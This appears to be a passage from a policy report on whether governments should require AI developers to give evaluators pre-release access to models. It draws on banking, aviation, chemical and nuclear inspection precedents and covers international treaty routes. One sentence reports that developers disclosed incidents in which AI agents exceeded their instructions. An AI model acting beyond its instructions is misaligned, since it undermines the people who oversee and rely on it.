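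Voluntary cooperation may depend on the possibility of a law. The Next Web argues that companies submit models for testing partly to avoid legislation, and that this incentive weakens when an administration says it prefers light regulation. If so, opponents of a legal duty should be wary of ruling one out permanently.

Finally, a statute would make access depend less on who is in office. Some companies have found that the government can interfere even without a law. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that, after the June restrictions on new models, some people in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation. O'Brien reported that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, described the restrictions as "No law. No process. No oversight". A statute can set deadlines and let companies appeal,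 but it cannot stop officials from pressuring them informally, which is how the White House interrupted AISI's access in September.

### Arguments against a duty

Opponents fear that if access were compulsory, companies would have lawyers instead of engineers deal with the government, and would volunteer less information. OpenAI and Anthropic have told AISI and CAISI where their safety filters are weak, although no law required it and the drafter of a law might not have thought to ask. If a careless remark could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would sensibly advise its engineers to answer only the questions they are asked.

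Companies sometimes disclose problems voluntarily. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves reported some of the summer's incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions. American campaign groups reply that the companies have not been fully open about incidents involving unreleased models. Nobody outside the companies can settle that disagreement, because an undisclosed incident leaves no public record.

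The Tony Blair Institute objects to making AISI a regulator because of a similar worry about trust. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to become a regulator and enforce safety standards under its present department. The separate regulator that the Commons committee proposes would partly meet the institute's objection. Trust also doesn't guarantee access. AISI had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for more than two years before it lost access, when the White House asked the companies to withhold their models.

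Others argue that the science of evaluation is too immature to write into law. Anthropic proposed transparency rules in July 2025 and warned that rigid government standards would work badly because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system.

This is a good argument against prescribing tests, but a weaker one against requiring access. A law could entitle evaluators to a near-final model, a version that does not refuse requests, and 20 working days to test them, without specifying which tests to run. Ministers or a regulator could update the list of versions and tools that developers must provide. If anything, evaluators who do not yet know which tests matter need more access, so that they can try several.

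A compulsory test could also give false assurance. Voluntary tests can too, but customers and judges may give more weight to a test the law requires. In a similar case, *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law barred a patient's state-law claims against the maker of a balloon catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before it went on sale. An AI law could avoid that outcome by stating that a completed test is no defence in court. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that findings lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true.

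The cost to small developers depends mostly on which developers the law covers. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A basic audit at $600,000, the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues give, would add less than half a percent. Staff time and a delayed launch could easily cost more than the audit. A startup that adapts somebody else's model for a few thousand dollars could not afford these costs, and Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have exempted small developers. But an exemption based on size or spending would also exempt some dangerous small models trained on the answers of large ones.

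### Could a government misuse its access?

The objection that officials might use access for their own ends became much less hypothetical in 2026. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the June directive against foreign users made Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 unavailable worldwide for 18 days, although officials let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again before the end. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and told reporters that he had found no risks that other public models did not also pose.

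In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the early users of their cybersecurity models. According to a repost of the CNBC article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), one unnamed source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future rollouts. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, called all engagement "voluntary" and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

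*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) tied the change to Gold Eagle, a new government program for finding and fixing software flaws. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described early access as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and reported confusion about the "trusted partner" program that grants it. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable, and without published criteria a rejected company cannot tell whether officials treated it fairly. However, none of these accounts shows that officials favored political allies.

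The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a clearer case of a government penalizing a developer. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and the case was still in court in June. The National Security Agency used Mythos despite the designation, which makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon was concerned only about security. The White House also dismissed CAISI director Collin Burns days into the job, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. An evaluator will find it hard to persuade developers that its judgments are neutral if its staff can lose their jobs over a political dispute.

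The government did all this without a duty of access. It used export controls, its power as a customer and informal requests, so keeping testing voluntary does not by itself protect companies from political pressure. A duty could still make matters worse by giving officials earlier knowledge of a model, and perhaps a version without refusals that an intelligence agency would like to use for its own hacking. Legislators could forbid evaluators to pass models to other agencies for operational use, require published criteria for any restriction, and let companies challenge demands in court. Those limits would protect companies better than the unwritten ones they rely on now, provided that courts enforced them quickly, since a ruling a year after a blocked launch would be of little help.

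### Where the main parties stand

The large developers accept some testing, and several accept some law, but they have mostly argued for disclosure or a single national standard. Anthropic endorsed California's disclosure law, SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had an agreement with CAISI or had signed the EU's code of practice. This would have let voluntary testing replace some legal duties. OpenAI's complaint in June 2026 about "this kind of government access process" was about officials approving its customers, not about testing.

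Google signed the EU code but warned against requirements that expose trade secrets, a concern that applies directly to access to weights and code. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Both companies later signed the White House accord, but making the accord law would not settle this dispute, because it does not commit them to giving government evaluators access.

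AISI said in October that it was not seeking to mandate requirements, but this is weak evidence of its staff's private views, because serving officials could hardly campaign for powers that ministers had not offered. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has criticized the developers' security, which is a separate issue from whether access should be compulsory. Ministers have left the question open. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

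The Trump administration says testing is voluntary, but its conduct in June and July gives reason to doubt that. Among civil society groups, ControlAI and the American campaign groups want binding rules, while Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord's self-regulation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants statutory access, but also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that has made AISI's work possible. It insists that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable.

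### Candour under compulsory inspection in banking and aviation

American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, which must show them their books. In 2012, when traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost more than $6 billion, the bank's main regulator had about 65 examiners on site. A Senate investigation found in 2013 that the bank had still left information about the trades out of its routine reports, and that the regulator had failed to follow up on signs of trouble.

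Examiners can also see a problem and fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had the access they needed, but the review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems in time.

Broader studies are more favorable to inspection. In 1983 a regulator of American savings banks moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its staff did not go. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche used the resulting drop in examinations as a natural experiment, and reported in 2021 that savings banks in that district took more risks. This is good evidence that examinations restrain banks, but the study did not measure how openly bankers talk to examiners. A 2019 study by Anna Costello, João Granja and Joseph Weber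 came closer to measuring this. It found that stricter regulators were more likely to make banks correct their financial reports. Inspection brought out information that the banks had not volunteered, but the study could not detect anything they had stopped telling examiners informally.

Banking law also offers an answer to the worry about lawyers. An American bank can give its regulator legally privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. A similar rule for AI would let a developer show evaluators its lawyers' assessment of an incident and still withhold it from people who might sue.

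A legal power achieves little if the regulator relies on the company to tell it where to look, as the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows. The plane needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about when MCAS could operate. As a result, the FAA left the software out of a report that shaped pilots' training.

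A House of Representatives investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had also withheld a simulator result. A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf said they perceived potential undue pressure. Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and by giving those employees more protection from interference.

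Opponents of a duty can cite the 737 MAX as proof that compulsion does not make companies candid. But Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep pilot training short, and would have had them under a voluntary system too. The case is better evidence that governments should not let a company's employees do their checking for them, and that evaluators should run their own tests. It also gives reason for concern about the embedded assessments at OpenAI, where the company approves the assessors' staff and can refuse their requests for more access.

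Confidential reporting by pilots gives the most direct evidence on candour. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report mistakes and near misses. It soon concluded that they would confide more readily in an organisation that could not punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA does not use the reports to punish pilots unless they involve accidents or crimes, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

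That number does not measure the share of mistakes that pilots report. Pilots are also individuals protecting their licences, whereas an AI developer is a company protecting a product. Even so, pilots work under compulsory licensing and inspection, and they have still volunteered a great deal of information to a body that does not punish them. Immunity attracts them partly because the FAA can otherwise penalise them, and a purely voluntary system would have no penalties to waive.

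This experience supports the Commons committee's idea of keeping the AI regulator separate from AISI, which could then receive confidential reports. But none of these industries offers a clean comparison of the same companies before and after a duty came into force, so the effect on AI developers remains uncertain.

### The factual questions that divide the two sides

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much power a government should have over a private company. Much of it turns on facts that somebody could establish:

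- **Would developers tell evaluators less?** The EU may provide the first evidence if the AI Office uses its power to evaluate a model. Researchers could compare what developers volunteer to the AI Office with what they volunteer to AISI, although a company that is under investigation will be guarded anyway.
- **How often do companies withhold a model that matters?** A public record of every model offered or refused would help to answer this. If refusals were rare and harmless, the case for a duty would be much weaker.
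- **Do government tests find dangers that developers miss?** OpenAI fixed two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but a fair measure would compare government findings with the developer's own results from before the test. If evaluators mostly repeat the company's work, compelling more access will add cost without much safety.
- **How long would a duty delay a launch?** If evaluators had to start with the final version instead of an early checkpoint, a test of 20 working days could postpone the launch by a month, and developers would have a better case against a duty.
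- **Would courts restrain officials in time?** Someone who expects judges to block a politically motivated demand within days can support a duty that someone who expects a two-year lawsuit would reasonably oppose. The answer probably differs between countries, and Anthropic's case against the Pentagon should provide some evidence about the United States.

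## How a duty of access could become international

If Britain imposed a duty of access, it would bind only companies that do business in Britain. Frontier developers are mostly American or Chinese, and they often launch the same model in many countries on the same day. Governments could extend the duty across borders by passing matching laws, accepting one another's test results, making access a condition of sale, or signing a treaty, among a few states or worldwide.

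A treaty normally binds only states, so each member must also pass laws that bind its companies, which can take years. In April 1997 the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons and requires members to allow inspections of chemical plants. Congress passed the law to implement it 18 months later, and inspectors did not enter an American commercial plant until 2000.

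### Routes from a pledge to a binding rule

Countries can make a joint pledge and then each write it into national law, as they did to end bank secrecy. At the G20 summit in London in 2009, leaders of the largest economies declared that "the era of banking secrecy is over", but the declaration was not legally binding. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the pledge into a detailed standard. Governments then passed laws requiring banks to report foreigners' accounts, and the first automatic exchanges took place in 2017. Countries also reviewed one another's laws, which made it harder for a government to sign up and then not act.

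For AI, matching laws would need the same definition of a covered model, the same list of what developers must show, and the same starting point for tests. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies told a parliamentary inquiry they would welcome more harmonised global standards. These companies may favor common rules because they expect them to be mild, and could still oppose a duty of access.

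Under mutual recognition, a developer goes through one test and several governments accept the results. OECD countries have done this for chemicals since 1981. A company tests a new pesticide once, in a laboratory that meets common standards, and the other countries must accept the data, though each still decides whether to allow the pesticide. This works only if governments trust one another's testers, and trust can take a long time to build. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but American officials did not finish approving every EU member's inspectorate until 2019.

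A government acting alone can also make access a condition of selling in its market. For more than a decade, China refused to let American inspectors fully examine the audit firms of Chinese companies listed in New York. A US law of 2020 threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. This is encouraging evidence that a state can obtain access inside a rival country, but it depended on Chinese companies badly wanting to stay on American exchanges. The EU has a large market and extensive legal powers. Britain's market is smaller, so a developer might launch there late rather than grant access.

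A treaty among a few states is easier to negotiate than a global one. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programs, created a joint agency in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. An AI treaty of this kind would achieve little unless its members included a country where frontier developers work. A British-American treaty could have changed the dispute of September 2026, because asking companies to withhold models from AISI might have put the US government in breach and given Britain grounds for a formal complaint. As it was, access returned after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes, according to the Telegraph report that Butcher cites.

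A global convention would need nearly every country that can train frontier models, a permanent staff of inspectors, rules for choosing what to inspect, and a procedure for dealing with a state that refuses. Several people have proposed parts of this. Ed Davey, leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, suggested that Britain host a global agency to prevent "reckless" development (Alencar, 2026, *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal*). The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, wants common safety standards, testing before deployment and incident reports within 72 hours (Free Press Journal, *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules*).

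### One model sold in three markets

The table compares how three of the routes would work for a developer that trains a model in Texas and wants to launch it in Britain, the EU and Japan on the same day. It assumes that Britain and Japan have passed duties of access, which neither has now. (Japan's AI law of 2025 contains no fines and relies on companies to cooperate.) For the convention, it also assumes that the United States has joined.

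| | Access as a condition of sale | Mutual recognition | Global convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | A British evaluator, the EU's AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute, separately | One of the three, on behalf of all | International inspectors, escorted by American officials |
| What they see | Whatever each country's law lists | A list that satisfies the strictest of the three laws | Whatever the treaty lists, with unrelated secrets shielded |
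| Who receives the findings | The developer and the authority that ran the test | The developer and all three authorities | The US government and the convention's governing council |
| Who can act | Each authority, in its own market | Each authority, in its own market | The US government, against the developer, and other members, by pressing the United States |

Three separate tests of 20 working days each would take 12 weeks if the developer could support only one evaluator at a time. Running them all at once would take four weeks, but the developer would need more engineers to answer questions. The duplication has some value because different teams may find different flaws, but a team might not be able to warn the others. Japan, for example, is outside the group of countries with which Britain plans to share information from its proposed cyber security powers. If Japan's duty had a similar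 limit on sharing, its institute might be unable to warn Britain.

Mutual recognition would save the developer time, but every government would depend on one team. If AISI led the test and missed a flaw, the EU and Japan would miss it too unless they ran their own checks. Governments might also draw different conclusions from the same report, so the EU could restrict a model that Japan allowed. If AISI had less access than EU law grants the AI Office, the AI Office might have to test the model again.

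Only the convention would give outsiders a right to examine the model in Texas while the developer's own staff were using it, even if the developer had no plans to sell it abroad. But the convention would depend heavily on the United States. If the US government declined to enforce its own law, the other members could complain and block the model in their own markets, but they could not make the developer stop using it.

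### The network of institutes and its joint tests

A network of government institutes already provides the beginnings of mutual recognition. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first guide to best practice.

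Members have also run tests together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried common methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, checking its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and how often it made things up when summarising text. A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages. A third, in 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

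These exercises were useful practice for mutual recognition, because institutes cannot rely on one another's scores until they know how much differences in set-up affect the results. They are not a precedent for compulsory access, because anyone could download the models in the first two exercises and the institutes did not need a developer's permission. Members also cannot use the network to demand an unreleased model or another member's report. Britain and the United States were both members when the White House asked developers to keep their models from AISI.

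### The Council of Europe's convention

The first treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. British officials helped build consensus during the negotiations, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, worked with the Council on HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. The negotiators finished in about two years, and Britain, the United States and the EU signed in September 2024. The treaty binds a state only once that state has ratified it.

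One provision, Article 16, comes close to addressing government access to models. It requires states to mandate testing of AI systems before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". The treaty does not specify who should do the testing or what they should see.

The treaty's other limits are more serious. Its rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each state can choose how to deal with other companies, including frontier developers selling to the public. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes most research on systems before they are in use, when pre-deployment evaluations take place. There are no inspectors, and states report on their progress to a conference of the parties, so a state could comply without giving an evaluator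 a right to see a model.

The negotiators probably worked quickly partly because they left so much for each state to decide. A treaty with inspectors would require states to agree on those matters.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to agree his Manchester Compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he told the UN in September 2026 that Britain could be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards". His guardrails for the agreement are the four principles he gave MPs on 30 November: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and AI for the public good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that people should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, and that AI should be built for science and medicine and kept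 away from bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts would require very little if METR's present work inside Anthropic counted as compliance. To make the checks dependable, countries would have to give the experts a legal right of entry and have someone other than the developer choose them. The experts would need to see the developer's internal controls as well as the model, because their job is to check how the developer manages risk. They would also need to report to someone who could act on a bad result. For an international version, countries would have to agree on whether an expert approved in London could inspect a company in California, and who would vet that expert.

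For now the British government is asking developers to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. It is also making AISI's expertise available to other countries, some of which might otherwise struggle to judge a test report. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. These standards could matter more than the wording of the guardrails, as the OECD's standard mattered more than the declaration on bank secrecy.

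G20 leaders normally work by consensus and issue non-binding declarations. Politico has described Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing", according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of its reporting. Enikos adds that internal disagreements and a tight timetable make international consensus very hard. A coalition would let Britain start with countries that already agree, and others could join later. If the United States and China stayed out, the coalition would fall short of what Chatham House thinks necessary, but members could still match their laws and share test results.

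MPs are considering a more formal agreement than the compact, which may be only a political pledge. Alongside its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a call for evidence on Britain's role in "securing a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027", which would be a treaty. Before its October hearing, the committee had also listed a question for developers about which common international requirements should be mandatory. The answer would largely determine how long a convention took. The eleven months between the Miami and Manchester summits are enough to agree on principles and perhaps a standard, but the history of arms inspection suggests that a treaty with inspectors would take far longer.

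### How chemical inspectors work without learning trade secrets

Supporters of an AI treaty often cite the Chemical Weapons Convention. One did so in a House of Lords debate in January 2026, noting that more than 98 percent of the world's nations had ratified it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The comparison is useful because chemical companies, like AI developers, had valuable secrets and worried that inspectors would take them.

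The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects commercial plants, and it carried out about 240 of these inspections a year before the pandemic. An ordinary plant gets five days' notice, and the inspectors normally stay no longer than 24 hours. They check that the plant makes what its government has declared and that nobody is producing banned chemicals there.

The CWC also allows challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another of cheating and inspectors go to the suspected site. The accused state cannot lawfully refuse, but it can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the inspectors to some of the buildings, which they pick at random, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to the most sensitive rooms. If it gives less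 than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the accusation another way.

Samples could reveal a company's recipe, so the state can limit the analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists and what they break down into. The OPCW's instruments have a mode that compares a sample with a database of relevant chemicals and hides everything else. The secure enclaves that OpenMined tested are similar in that the two sides agree in advance which results may be released. OPCW inspectors also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

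The treaty took 17 years to negotiate and bring into force. Formal work began in 1980, and in 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials later had second thoughts about letting foreigners into their secret sites. British officials, meanwhile, had practised inspections at military sites in Britain and found that they could protect most secrets by managing what inspectors saw. Chemical companies also hosted trial inspections and helped to write the rules for industry. The negotiators finished in 1992, and the treaty took effect in 1997.

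### Nuclear inspectors and the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to concentrate on nuclear material governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly at a site the agency visited regularly. The IAEA started work on stronger rules in 1993, and its board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997.

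A state that adopts the protocol must declare much more, including nuclear research without nuclear material and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can then visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths to look for traces of undeclared uranium or plutonium.

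The protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, among other reasons. But the arrangements must not stop the IAEA from obtaining "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. An AI law could use a similar test, letting a developer withhold anything as long as the evaluators could still answer the question they were sent to investigate.

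A 2004 dispute with Brazil shows how such a compromise can work, although Brazil had not adopted the protocol and the dispute arose under its older agreements. Brazil refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying that it needed to protect its technology. The two sides settled on screens that hid the centrifuges but left the surrounding pipes and valves visible, so the inspectors could track the uranium going in and out without learning how the machines worked.

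The model text was approved in 1997, but a protocol binds a state only once that state brings its own into force. The United States signed its protocol in 1998 and did not bring it into force until 2009. More than 140 states now have one, but a few countries with important nuclear programs have stayed out. Iran applied its protocol for some years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

### Why nobody has used a challenge inspection

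No member of the CWC has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Myanmar of violations, but it has not asked the OPCW to send inspectors under this procedure.

A state that requests an inspection takes a considerable risk. It may have to reveal what its spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. The accused state might also request an inspection in return. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and the host can take up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them into the site. A state that is cheating can therefore have five days to hide the evidence.

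Governments have also had less confrontational options, such as asking the other state for an explanation. In Syria, the OPCW investigated reports of chemical attacks through a special mission, with the Syrian government's agreement. Each year, a first request for a challenge inspection would look like a more serious accusation, which gives governments another reason not to make one.

The power to inspect may still deter cheating even if it is never used, but nobody can measure this effect. National laws may also have weakened that power. The American law that implements the CWC lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

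The Additional Protocol has been used more, probably because no state has to accuse another. IAEA staff decide where to go and routinely visit plants in friendly countries. An AI convention should also allow inspections without an accusation. Britain would be very reluctant to accuse the United States of hiding a dangerous model, but it could easily support an agency that inspected every large developer each year.

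### Where the comparison fails for software

The IAEA can do much of its work by accounting. If a plant received 100 kilograms of uranium and can show only 90, inspectors know that something is wrong. Accounting would not reveal that somebody had copied a model, because the original would still be there. Two terabytes of weights could be sent in about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, so the five-day delay in a challenge inspection would be far too long.

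Chemical inspectors also know what to look for, because the CWC lists the main chemicals of concern, and a sample either contains one or does not. AI evaluators have no such list. They have to run experiments to find out what a model can do, and countries have not agreed on how much capability is too much. A treaty could require tests without settling that question, but its members would then argue over the results.

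Managed access is also harder for AI models. Brazil could put a screen around its centrifuges because inspectors only needed to follow the uranium. In white-box tests, evaluators need to examine the weights, which are also the developer's main secret. A secure enclave could act as the screen if it proves workable for white-box tests and rival states trust the chip. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could do more research on subjects such as verification, where it might serve as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

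In some ways software is easier to inspect than a chemical factory. Evaluators in London can test a model in Texas without travelling, and they can repeat a test exactly. They can also take a digital fingerprint of the weights and later check that the developer is selling the same version.

The largest training runs still need buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so a treaty could require states to declare their big data centers and let inspectors visit them. This would be fairly similar to the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites. The visits would help inspectors find hidden training runs, but they would not catch people running a stolen or downloaded model, because that takes far fewer chips.

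## Why countries may refuse: sovereignty, rivalry and trade rules

An international duty of access would need the consent of the United States, and probably of China, because nearly all frontier developers work in those two countries. Neither government has agreed that foreign officials should have a right to examine unreleased models. The obstacles are mostly political. Trade agreements that restrict demands for source code are a weaker legal barrier than they appear, because a carefully written law could avoid most of their effect.

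### What can other countries offer in return?

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that it is unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain will have access to the most advanced AI. This weakens any threat to close the British market. Suppose ministers banned a new model because its developer would not let AISI test it. British banks and hospitals would then have to use older models to look for flaws in their software, while attackers abroad might have the new one. The developer would know this and could wait for ministers to change their minds.

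The history of nuclear inspection is discouraging. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and received a promise of help with civilian nuclear power. The five recognised nuclear powers had no duty to accept inspections, although all of them later let the IAEA into some civilian sites. Under an AI treaty, the countries with the most advanced technology would instead have to accept inspection at the request of countries that have much less to offer them.

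Middle powers, the countries below superpower rank, could bargain better as a group. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), they increasingly see the need to cooperate, and Britain should help them. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together make up roughly 30 percent of the world economy, slightly more than the United States. A developer can delay a launch in Britain at little cost, but staying out of all those markets would be very expensive.

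All the group's members would have to keep their conditions, though. A developer could offer its newest model to whichever member dropped them first, giving that member's businesses an advantage over their neighbours. Even a united group could probably secure tests only of models that developers want to sell. It would be much less likely to win a right to enter a laboratory in Texas or Hangzhou, because a company could give up the foreign sales and keep using the model at home.

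### American opposition to global control

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department, rejected efforts to create a global framework for governing AI. He told a summit in Washington that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The administration preferred partnerships among free-market economies.

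The United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, then got similar language into a G20 document. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and said in their statement of 2 September that each country should decide its own approach and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for countries to discuss the subject together (G20, 2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said all 20 countries had agreed. That would include Britain, whose prime minister went to the UN less than three weeks later to propose a single set of global principles.

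The ministers also endorsed a longer text, the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which repeats the sentence about sovereignty. It recommends that governments apply existing sector rules where appropriate, add new rules only to fill gaps in the old ones, and consider what people lose when adoption is delayed. It promotes voluntary cooperation between countries. Neither document mentions testing unreleased models for dangerous capabilities.

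All this is a bigger problem for a treaty than for a national law. The statement is not binding, and a country that is free to make its own AI policy can presumably demand access to models sold on its territory. The principle about gaps even supports such a demand. Existing rules for cars, medicines and banks do not cover an unreleased general-purpose model that can break into company networks, so a duty of access would not duplicate them.

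Trump, blunter than his ministers, told the UN on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He added that his government would watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice. Not all American developers share his view. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were heading to the UN to ask for oversight (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026), though asking for oversight in general is easier than letting foreign officials inspect a model's weights.

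President Trump's main worry is China. He acknowledged a need for some regulation but feared giving up the American lead, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). By November his tone had changed a little. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He still didn't want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, and Reuters added that it was unclear how much regulation he had in mind.

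Two other signs of movement came in the autumn. The White House accord included a reference to future "laws or regulations", which Basu called vague. In October the administration dropped its objection to AISI's tests, which The Straits Times described as a softer stance on international safety efforts. Trump may therefore accept more regulation at home and let companies cooperate with an ally, but neither is close to giving a foreign government a legal right to inspect an American company.

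The United States has accepted foreign inspectors before, at chemical plants and civilian nuclear sites, after reserving the right to protect national security. A treaty on AI would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 voted. The president could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it just as easily.

Washington would more easily accept an arrangement in which CAISI tested American models and shared the results with allies, because no foreign official would have to enter an American company. The allies would need to trust CAISI's findings, which would be harder if its senior staff answered to the White House.

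### What China says it would accept

China's official position is more favourable to international rules. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for a testing system based on levels of risk and supported talks at the UN on a new international body. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters.

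None of these proposals would give a foreign evaluator the right to test a Chinese model. The 2023 initiative also stresses respect for national sovereignty, so Beijing and Washington are closer on this point than their speeches suggest. China let American inspectors into its audit firms only when its companies risked being delisted from American exchanges. That record is probably a better guide to how China would treat AI inspectors than its support for the UN.

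Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* covers several meetings, including the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split technical standards. A British test result might then count in Tokyo and Ottawa but not in Beijing, and a developer selling to both sides would need two sets of tests. They also see a risk of "hollowness" in new international mechanisms, a description that would fit a body that held discussions but could not examine a model.

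Talks between the United States and China on AI have produced little. After meeting Xi in May, Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026), a repost of a story from The Hill. Before their September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Beijing might describe its position differently.

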